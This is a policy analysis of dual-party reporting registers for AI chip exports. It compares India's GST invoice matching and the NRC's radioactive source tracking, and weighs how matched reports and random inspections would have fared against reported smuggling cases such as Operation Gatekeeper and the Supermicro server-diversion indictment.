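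Treating silence as consent also helps a dishonest seller. The reseller that sent 500 accelerators to China, for example, reported selling them to a real university in Malaysia. If the notice goes to a general address at the university and nobody opens it, the register will show the university as the confirmed owner after the deadline. That is worse than a seller-only register, where officials would at least know that nobody had checked the claim.

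If officials treat silence as an alert, they have a reason to call the university, but they also get 1,800 alerts, most of them presumably because buyers forgot to answer. Reminders would reduce the number. The rule could also keep the seller responsible for the chips until the buyer answers, which would give it a reason to press the buyer for an answer. As a compromise, the rule could accept silence as consent only from companies with a long record of accurate answers.

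### India's invoices

India has tried several versions of this design on a very large scale. Its goods and services tax (GST), a form of VAT, began in July 2017. Under the original plan, each seller would list its invoices in a return called GSTR-1, and the tax system would copy them into a draft of the buyer's return, GSTR-2. The buyer would then accept, correct or reject each invoice and add any that the seller had left out. According to TaxTMI, paying and settling the tax would rely on matching 100 percent of invoices.

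The government suspended the buyer's return before the end of 2017. Businesses instead filed a summary return, GSTR-3B, that gave their total tax and total credit without listing invoices. In its first GST audit, India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), found that there was still no invoice matching two years after the launch, according to BloombergQuint's *India's Auditor Pulls Up Government For Not Making GST Compliance Simple*. The CAG said complicated returns and technical glitches had led the government to back away from matching, which left the system open to fraudulent credit claims. Business Standard's *GST technical glitches behind input tax credit frauds* quotes much the same finding from the CAG's 2021 report.

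Sellers were still listing their invoices, though, and the tax system used those lists to fill in a statement for each buyer. The first version, GSTR-2A, changed whenever a supplier filed. A later version, GSTR-2B, is a fixed monthly statement. The government also began to limit each buyer's credit to what its suppliers had declared. According to a text on TaxGuru, the CAG noted "significant progress" on both in 2020–21 but wanted further steps.

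India thus put pressure on sellers without a second report from buyers. A business risked losing its credit if its supplier hadn't filed, so it had reason to complain to the supplier, but a chip buyer has no such credit to lose.

### Buyers get a say again

Since October 2024, buyers have been able to respond to individual invoices through the Invoice Management System (IMS). GSTN, the company that runs the tax's computer network, presents it in *Frequently Asked Questions on IMS* (2024) as a way to make reconciliation easier. Deloitte's *Introduction of Invoice Management System* sets out what each response does. An accepted invoice counts towards the buyer's credit and a rejected one doesn't. The buyer can also leave an invoice pending until a later month, up to a legal time limit. If the buyer does nothing, the system treats the invoice as accepted.

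That default is reasonable for a tax credit because the buyer usually wants the credit, and a seller that invents a sale owes tax on it, unless the seller disappears before paying. Reporting chip transfers gives neither party such an incentive. The Malaysian university gains nothing by answering, and the reseller that named it owes nothing on the false sale.

GSTN has since had to restrict the "pending" option. A business can now keep a credit note pending for only one tax period, which is a month or a quarter, according to EY's *GSTN issues advisory on the changes introduced in the Invoice Management System* (2025). A credit note cancels part of an invoice, so accepting one usually reduces the buyer's credit, which some buyers will want to delay. A chip buyer could abuse a similar option by leaving a delivery pending until it had moved the servers on. A chip rule should therefore let buyers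 keep a delivery pending for days rather than months.

Sellers can see how their customers have responded, according to CAalley's *Advisory on IMS on Supplier View* (2024). This helps an honest seller correct a mistake quickly. In a chip register, a dishonest reseller would also learn that its supposed customer had just denied buying anything, so the authority should probably investigate a rejection before showing it to the seller.

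GSTN also wanted to stop sellers from reporting one figure on their invoices and another on the summary return. EY's *GSTN issues advisory on hard-locking of auto-populated values in Form GSTR-3B* (2024) describes a plan to lock the tax figure that the system copies into the summary, tentatively from January 2025. A seller who found a mistake would have to correct the invoice record. A chip register needs the same rule, because a corrected total is useless if the serial numbers behind it are wrong.

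From October 2025 the system also covers imports, as ICAI's *Advisory* (2025) explains. The importer responds to a customs entry that it filed itself, so its acceptance is hardly independent evidence.

The audits so far give little evidence of how well confirmation works, and they don't show how often buyers check an invoice before accepting it or letting the system accept it for them. CAG's *Report No. 20 of 2026* (2026) examined features that GSTN had added between April 2019 and March 2023, before the IMS existed. Most worked, but the auditors found nine deficiencies in the part that handles returns, and five functions that didn't work as intended. In Gujarat, auditors looked at mismatches between suppliers' invoices and buyers' credit claims. Of the 340 cases in which they accepted the explanation, 45 (13 percent) were caused by taxpayers' data-entry errors, according to A2Z Taxcorp's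 *CAG flags Rs 1,234 crore unverifiable GST records amid systemic lapses*.

### Radioactive sources

Tax invoices record money. The closest existing register of dangerous objects with serial numbers is probably the National Source Tracking System, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs for the more hazardous sealed radioactive sources. Hospitals use them to irradiate blood, and industrial firms use them to inspect welds. The government worries that someone could use one in a "dirty bomb", which would spread radioactive material.

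The NRC requires a full report from both parties. Under eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, the licensee that transfers a source and the licensee that receives it must each report the transaction by the close of the next business day. Each names the other and gives the serial number. The sender also gives an estimated arrival date, so the NRC knows when to expect the second report. Licensees must correct an error within five business days of discovering it. Every January they check the database against the sources they hold and confirm that the database is correct. These details could change because the NRC is rewriting its radiation-protection rules. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists February 2027 for the final version.

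The NRC had also considered requiring two people in each company to check every report before sending it. Ten of the twelve commenters on data quality opposed extra requirements, and the agency dropped the idea because it would be too heavy a burden, particularly for small licensees (Federal Register, 2006). The agency pointed out that the system would flag any mismatch between the sender's and receiver's information. Having a report from the other company therefore made a second checker within each company less necessary.

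The NRC did let some recipients confirm a record instead of reporting independently. It planned to let a company receiving an import confirm a pending record with a click if the import notice already contained the details. Waste sites may copy the sender's description, because opening the container would expose workers to radiation. One commenter objected that nobody should assume the source is inside, and mentioned sites that had struggled to work out afterwards what had happened to their material. The NRC decided that seals on the packages were enough. The radiation concern doesn't apply to chip buyers, who can safely open a crate of servers and read the labels.

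The rule also covers sources that sit inside a larger device, as they often do. Companies must report the source's serial number and may add the device's. A chip register could likewise require each accelerator's serial number and make the server's optional. That would prevent the mismatch between ten servers and the 80 accelerators inside them.

### Nineteen percent overdue

The National Source Tracking System started in December 2008. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010) provides some of the best available evidence on how two-sided reporting works for physical items. In December 2009, 106 of 560 transfers (19 percent) had gone at least six months without a receipt record. In April 2010, 242 of 1,276 shipments (also 19 percent) were at least 30 days overdue.

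NRC staff told the auditors that nobody had reported a tracked source lost or missing during the audit. They said some shipments lacked receipts because the receipts were stuck in a backlog, or because companies had reported shipments that never took place or sources too weak to need tracking. Duplicates were another cause. If the receiver's report arrived first, the receiver had to create a placeholder for the shipment, and the sender's report then created the same shipment again. The receipt would presumably be attached to the placeholder, leaving the duplicate without one.

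The auditors blamed most of the trouble on paper reporting. The NRC had designed an online system, but only 41 percent of licensees had a user with access to it by May 2010. To get access, users needed a notarised identity form, a smart card and a card reader, and nearly half of those surveyed had waited two to six months. Most licensees without access faxed their reports to a contractor, whose staff typed them in. During one week in April 2010, senders entered 48 percent of shipments online, while receivers entered only 28 percent of receipts online.

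These were about 1,300 licensed companies and institutions, which regulators already inspected. A chip authority should expect a worse start from resellers it has never heard of, and should be careful about how hard it makes logging in. Strict identity checks help against shell companies, but in this case they led honest users to go back to faxing.

The work seems modest. NRC's *Information Collection* (2025) estimates 17,825 responses a year from 977 respondents, taking 2,181 hours in total. That is about seven minutes per response, more than twice the three minutes assumed above for a chip buyer's report. At that rate, 100,000 buyer reports would cost about $730,000 a year instead of $300,000.

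### Did the receiver measure anything?

For uranium, plutonium and thorium, the United States has a form that combines a second report with a confirmation. NRC's *Instructions for Completing Nuclear Material Transaction Reports* cover Form 741. The shipper files it by the end of the next working day and sends the receiver a copy. The receiver then has ten days to file its own response, with a code that shows what it did:

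| Code | What the receiver reports | An equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
| B | The shipment arrived, and the receiver accepts the shipper's weights | "We accept the seller's list" |
| E | The shipment arrived, and the receiver made its own measurements | "We read the serial numbers ourselves" |
| N | The shipment arrived, and the receiver will settle the quantities later | "The crates are here but still closed" |

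A receiver that uses code N generally has 45 days to determine the quantity of highly enriched uranium and 60 days for less sensitive material. If the two parties' measurements differ by a statistically significant amount, they must resolve the difference and correct its cause.

The codes are the most useful feature for a chip register. With only an "accept" button, the authority couldn't tell a buyer who had read 80 serial numbers from one who had read none. With separate codes, it could send inspectors to the companies that always accept the seller's list. A buyer could lie about having read the numbers, but a false statement would be easier to punish than carelessness.

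Form 741 also shows how a second report can add no information. When a US company exports material, the database normally fills in the foreign receiver's half from the shipper's figures. The two halves agree because they have one source, as they do when a European bank reports both sides of a derivatives contract. A chip authority may also have to copy the seller's figures for buyers it can't reach, but it should label those halves as copies and leave them out of its matching rate.

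### Making the shipper report the silence

Hazardous waste rules deal with a missing confirmation differently. In the United States, each load travels with a manifest signed by the company that produced the waste, the carriers and the disposal site. If the producer doesn't get a copy with the disposal site's signature, it must try to find out what happened to the load and then file an exception report with the authorities. For many years, large producers had 35 days to start asking and 45 days to file.

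The waste producer makes the first telephone call about a late receipt, so officials don't have to chase every one. The producer has a strong motive to call because it can remain liable for cleaning up waste that someone else dumped. A chip seller would have a comparable motive only if the rule kept it responsible until the buyer answered.

The shipper has to file the exception report, so it won't help when the shipper is hiding something. The waste rules partly cover that case by giving the disposal site duties too. The site must report any load that arrives without a manifest, and it must deal with significant discrepancies, such as a difference of one drum in a truckload for waste in containers. A chip register would need the first of these duties to cover the 800 sales that sellers never reported.

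### What the buyer should enter unseen

Confirmation reduces alarms partly by hiding mistakes. In the earlier example of 100,000 transfers, with mistakes in 3 percent of reports, two independent reports per transfer produced about 5,900 false alarms. If buyers instead confirm a pre-filled list, and only one in five checks it against the machines, they correct about 600 of the sellers' 3,000 mistakes. The other 2,400 wrong numbers go into the register marked as confirmed, and may stay there until someone tries to sell or inspect the machines.

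The authority can keep most of the convenience by hiding only the answers worth testing:

| Information | What the buyer sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sale code, product name, export classification | The seller's entry | The buyer has little to add, and the code links the two records |
| Serial numbers and how many there are | A blank field | The buyer can read them off the machines |
| Supplier's name | A blank field | A different answer may reveal a middleman |
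| Date of receipt | A blank field | The seller knows only when it expected delivery |
| Address where the machines now are | A blank field | The seller may know only a warehouse |
| The buyer's ultimate owner | A blank field | The seller would have copied this from the buyer |

Once the buyer has submitted its answers, the system can show any that differ from the seller's and prompt the buyer to check them. This would help honest companies find typing errors. The system should keep the first answer as well as the corrected one. Otherwise a buyer could type anything and then copy the seller's answers without leaving a record.

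Buyers could still copy the serial numbers from the invoice. To make that harder, the authority could pick one or two machines in each delivery and ask for a second number that is on the hardware but not on the invoice. The manufacturer would have to give the authority those numbers in advance. The check would catch a buyer who hadn't looked at the hardware, or a delivery with machines missing, but not a buyer who was working with the seller.

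### One server arrives

Suppose reseller C sells data centre D a server with eight accelerators. C's records list their numbers as 0101 to 0108. Before the server ships, a technician at C replaces the faulty 0107 with 0212 and doesn't tell the office. C ships the server on 3 May and files its report the next day, listing 0107. The server reaches D on 6 May, and D has ten days to respond.

| What D does | What the register then shows |
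|---|---|
| Accepts a pre-filled list without looking | 0107 belongs to D, and 0212 still belongs to C; both entries are wrong |
| Reads the server and types in eight numbers | Seven matches, with 0107 reported only by C and 0212 only by D |
| Doesn't answer, and silence is consent | The same two wrong entries |
| Doesn't answer, and silence is an alert | C is still responsible for the server, and both companies get a query |
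| Rejects the record because no server came | C is still the owner and has to show the server or proof of delivery |

If D enters the numbers itself, one phone call should settle the matter. C corrects its report, and the faulty accelerator goes back under C's name.

If D only clicks "accept", C has an accelerator in its workshop that officially belongs to D. An honest company would probably never notice, but a dishonest one could swap parts on purpose, repair 0107 and sell it to a smuggler. An inspector who visited C and asked about 0107 would learn that D had confirmed receiving it, and D would have to explain where it went.

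If C never files, D gets no notice and the whole server stays in C's name. The authority then depends on D's staff knowing that they have to report the delivery themselves. The manufacturer could at least tell them by putting a label with the register's web address on each server.

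## What does matching miss when both parties hide a transfer?

Matching exposes a hidden transfer as long as the seller or the buyer reports it truthfully. A smuggler and its customer can defeat matching by both staying silent or by filing false reports that agree. A smuggler can also buy from an honest company, report the purchase correctly, and then send the chips somewhere forbidden.

Suppose reseller C is the registered owner of 500 accelerators, which reach China in one of these ways:

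| What happens | Reports the authority gets | Owner on the register |
|---|---|---|
| C sells the chips to a Chinese company, and neither reports it | None | C |
| C sends the chips to China, and an accomplice in Malaysia confirms buying them | Two that agree | The accomplice |
| C sells the chips in good faith to a shell company, which reports the purchase and later sends them to China | Two that agree about the first sale, none about the second transfer | The shell company |

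If both sides stay silent, the authority has no unmatched report to follow up, and the two-list estimate leaves these chips out as well.

The false sale to an accomplice resembles the reseller's false sale to a real university in Malaysia, except that the accomplice confirms the sale. This takes more effort than reporting nothing, because the accomplice becomes the listed owner and has to produce the chips if an inspector asks for them. Each company has also made a false statement that prosecutors can use against it.

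The shell company is harder to deal with because C has done nothing wrong. The only hidden transfer is the later one, made by a company that may exist only to make it.

### When silence is normal

A missing report is useful evidence of dishonesty only if honest buyers usually file. Suppose buyers with something to hide never report. If 95 percent of honest buyers do, dishonest buyers are 20 times as likely as honest ones not to report (100 percent against 5 percent). If only 5 percent of honest buyers report, because the authority can't compel buyers in their country, the ratio falls to about 1.05 and the authority learns almost nothing from a missing report.

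Some of these buyers may be in China and buying legally. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a January 2026 rule under which BIS reviews licence applications for certain older AI chips for China case by case, rather than presuming it will refuse them as it did before. A US seller could report such a sale without its Chinese customer ever filing a matching report. BIS could make a missing report more informative by refusing to license a second order until the customer had reported the first, but this wouldn't affect buyers who never apply for a licence.

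### Two reports in four known cases

The Malaysian shell company that bought about 2,400 H100s shows how a hidden transfer can follow a sale that both seller and buyer report accurately. Grunewald and Fist take the case from journalism by The Information, not from a court finding. The Information relied on procurement documents and interviews with eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and authorised distributors.

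Under a dual-party duty, the supplier and the shell company would each have had to report the first sale, and their reports would have matched. When the chips left for China, the shell company and the Chinese company behind it might have had to file a second pair of reports. The CNAS draft covers transfers between affiliated companies, but the shell company could have kept legal ownership and shipped the chips to its parent. In that case, only a rule covering changes of location would have required a report. Either way, neither company was likely to file one, so there would have been no unmatched report to reveal the transfer.

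In **Operation Gatekeeper**, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

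The complaint against Gong alleges that his co-conspirators used straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for somebody else, and falsely indicated that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. If the rule covered sales within the United States, the supplier and the straw purchaser would both have had to report the first sale. The CNAS draft would not have covered a purely domestic sale, because it requires a foreign element.

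Whether matching reports would have revealed a gap depends on whom the supplier named as the buyer. If it named a straw purchaser that reported its own purchase, the two reports would have matched. If it named a real company that had bought nothing, there would have been no buyer's report to match the supplier's. The straw purchaser and the people it was buying for should also have reported the transfer between them, but presumably none of them would have.

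**The server-diversion indictment.** The largest of the four cases became public in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of a US server manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The manufacturer is Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

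Prosecutors allege that the three men had a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers that were really for customers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and some news reports, including *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), describe a $2.5 billion scheme. The Department of Justice alleges that at least $510 million worth reached China during a few weeks in April and May 2025, but it gives no figure for any other period.

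Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. AsiaOne's article of the same title (2026) says the plea covers four counts. Of the other two defendants, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

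The manufacturer and Company-1 would both have had to report the sales between them, and their reports would have matched because Company-1 did buy the servers. Also requiring them to name the end user might not have helped. The indictment alleges that the defendants and executives at Company-1 prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, so the two companies would probably have given the same false answer. Company-1 and its customers in China would then have had to report the onward transfers, but there is no reason to think they would have done so.

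Comparing the buyer's and seller's reports would have shown no gap for Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that rented servers to Chinese firms, because a rule about changes of owner covers its purchases but not its rentals. Grunewald describes the company's business arrangement and does not report a conviction for smuggling.

Pairing might therefore have flagged one of the four cases, and only if the alleged conspirators had named a real company. The cases are a poor sample because they include only schemes that somebody discovered. We also can't tell from them how many sellers would be deterred by knowing that an honest buyer would report.

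### How many people have to keep quiet

Wages are among the most accurately reported figures on US tax returns, even though an employer and a worker could hide them together in the same way. If both agreed to report $10,000 less than the worker's real wage, their reports would match, and at a tax rate of 30 percent they would save $3,000, which they could share.

In the model in *Why can modern governments tax so much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016), employers' reports would be useless if employers and workers could collude freely. But a firm with many employees can't sustain false reports if it also keeps accurate business records, because any one employee may reveal the deception. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) point out in an earlier version that the employee may do so by accident. A large firm needs accurate records to run its business, and many of its staff use them.

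The effect of numbers is easy to calculate. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden sale has a 2 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* of them keep quiet is 0.98 to the power *n*:

| People who know | Chance that at least one reveals it within a year |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

The 2 percent is invented, and the model explains a pattern in taxation without measuring how often people talk about smuggling. It does suggest that Nvidia, the large server makers and the big cloud companies would find it hard to hide a sale. They need serial numbers for stock control, repairs and warranties, so a sale missing from the official records would also have to be missing from several departments' records. A reseller with three employees would find it easier to hide a sale, and the model doesn't apply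 to a shell company run by one person.

Even in a large company, only the people who know about a hidden transfer can reveal it, and they may be a small fraction of the staff. The Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants had to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. That is consistent with the theory, since they evidently couldn't tell the whole company about the plan. But most of the manufacturer's staff would have seen a real order from a real customer, with records that agreed. The people who could have revealed the rest of the plan were mostly outside the manufacturer, at Company-1, among the brokers and perhaps at the logistics firm that handled the servers.

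Wages also differ from chips because every worker knows what she was paid and can contradict the employer's figure. A chip seller's employees may know nothing about the second sale, even if they know everything about the first.

A reward would raise the chance that someone reports a hidden transfer. Grunewald and Fist say that BIS already pays for some reports of violations, but too little to make much difference. They estimate that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. If an informant received 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, as under the securities regulator's programme, a $200 million penalty would yield a reward of $20 million to $60 million, far more than a warehouse worker is likely to get for keeping quiet. The incentive is weaker when the violator is a shell company with no assets, because the reward comes out of the penalty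 and the government may have trouble collecting it.

### Asking to see the chip

Random inspections can detect a hidden transfer even if nobody discloses it. If C has secretly sold its 500 accelerators, the register still lists them as C's, and an inspector can ask C to produce one. The same request would expose an accomplice or a shell company. If the shell company has disappeared, its failure to answer is a good reason to investigate.

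The 2023 CNAS paper calculates how many chips BIS would have to inspect to have a chance *p* of detecting *N* missing chips when there are *S* controlled chips on the register. It uses *S* = 1 million, *N* = 10,000 and *p* = 90 percent.

One chip in a hundred is then missing, so a chip picked at random has a 99 percent chance of being where it should be. The chance that *n* randomly picked chips are all in place is 0.99 to the power *n*. BIS wants this to be no more than 10 percent, which gives:

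*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*) = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) = 229

To have the same chance in any six-month period, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year, which the paper rounds to one chip in every 2,000. With 10 million chips on the register and the same 10,000 missing, BIS would need about 5,000 inspections a year. In 2021, it carried out about 1,000 end-use checks on all the goods it controls.

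The method is much better at finding large losses than small ones:

| Missing chips, out of 1 million | Inspections for a 90% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one with 229 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 229 | 90% |
| 2,400, as in the Malaysian case | 958 | 42% |
| 500, as in the example of reseller C | 4,604 | 11% |

CNAS chose 10,000 because it wanted to detect large-scale smuggling, not every stolen chip, and 10,000 is roughly the size of a large AI training cluster. If all 229 chips turn up, some chips could still be missing, but BIS would probably have noticed if 10,000 were.

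### What the formula assumes

The inspector must choose the chips at random from the whole register, even though visiting a single site is easier for six officers. Suppose 100 companies hold 10,000 chips each, and one of them has sent all of its chips to China. If BIS inspects 229 chips at one randomly chosen company, it has a 1 percent chance of choosing the company that sent its chips away. If it instead draws a total of 229 chips from the whole register, it has a 90 percent chance of asking to see at least one that is missing.

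BIS could improve the odds by concentrating inspections on riskier owners. If trusted cloud companies held half of the million chips, and all 10,000 missing ones came from the other half, 114 inspections in that other half would be enough. CNAS suggests inspecting trusted companies less often, and perhaps exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer while these remain a small part of the market. Like the threshold in the 2025 draft, that exemption would give smugglers a reason to split their orders.

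The missing chips also have to be on the register, because BIS can't pick a chip that the manufacturer never reported or that its owner has falsely written off as scrap.

Honest mistakes can also make chips appear to be missing. If one entry in a hundred is out of date because somebody forgot to report a sale, 229 inspections will find about two chips missing without any smuggling. Matching helps because two reports of each sale should leave fewer wrong entries.

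Finally, the formula assumes that an inspector always recognises a missing chip. If owners could fool inspectors half the time, BIS would need about 459 inspections instead of 229. If the company holding all the missing chips could fool every inspector, no number of inspections would be enough.

### Inspections that can be fooled

The Supermicro indictment suggests that this is a serious weakness. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors after the real servers had gone to China. EconoTimes reports that the auditors counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

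An inspector who counts servers and reads their labels can therefore get a wrong result, even after checking thousands. CNAS proposed a stricter procedure. Every two weeks, BIS would pick serial numbers and tell the owners to send in those chips at short notice. Staff at one of about 30 US commercial offices abroad would look for tampering, read the chip's identifier with a plug-in scanner, and return the chip within a day or two. A non-working replica should fail that test.

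The inspection deadline must be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China. CNAS assumes that bringing one back would be too difficult or too easy to detect, but nobody has tested this. Removing a chip from a working server inconveniences the owner, but CNAS calculates that data centres already replace failed chips 10 to 100 times as often as they would have to remove chips for inspection.

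A small pilot using BIS's existing inspectors might cost less than $1 million. The full programme would cost about $10.9 million a year. Nearly all of that is fixed costs such as salaries, so the cost per inspection would fall from almost $22,000 at 500 inspections a year to about $2,400 at 5,000.

Two years later, Grunewald and Fist were less confident in inspections. They call manual, one-off location checks insufficient, partly because smugglers can easily defeat them. They prefer software-based location checks, which could cover every chip and so detect the loss of 500 as easily as the loss of 10,000.

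### Clues outside the two reports

Some checks have worked without a register. Morrison Foerster describes charges from August 2025 against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company that allegedly sent AI chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The company failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. Customs officers can also find shipments, and in Operation Gatekeeper the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

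Inspectors can use matched reports to decide where to look. If both parties had been required to report, the register would have listed about $2.5 billion of servers under Company-1. An official could then have asked whether the company had enough electricity, cooling and floor space to run them. BIS already treats a lack of these as a warning sign in its May 2025 guidance.

Payments also leave a record. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. ALX allegedly received about $1 million from a Chinese company that none of its paperwork listed as a recipient of the chips. A transfer report that named only the buyer would omit the payer, even though the seller knows whose account the money came from. Adding the payer's name to the seller's report would take an honest company very little effort, and it could show that a shell company in Malaysia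 was spending somebody else's money.
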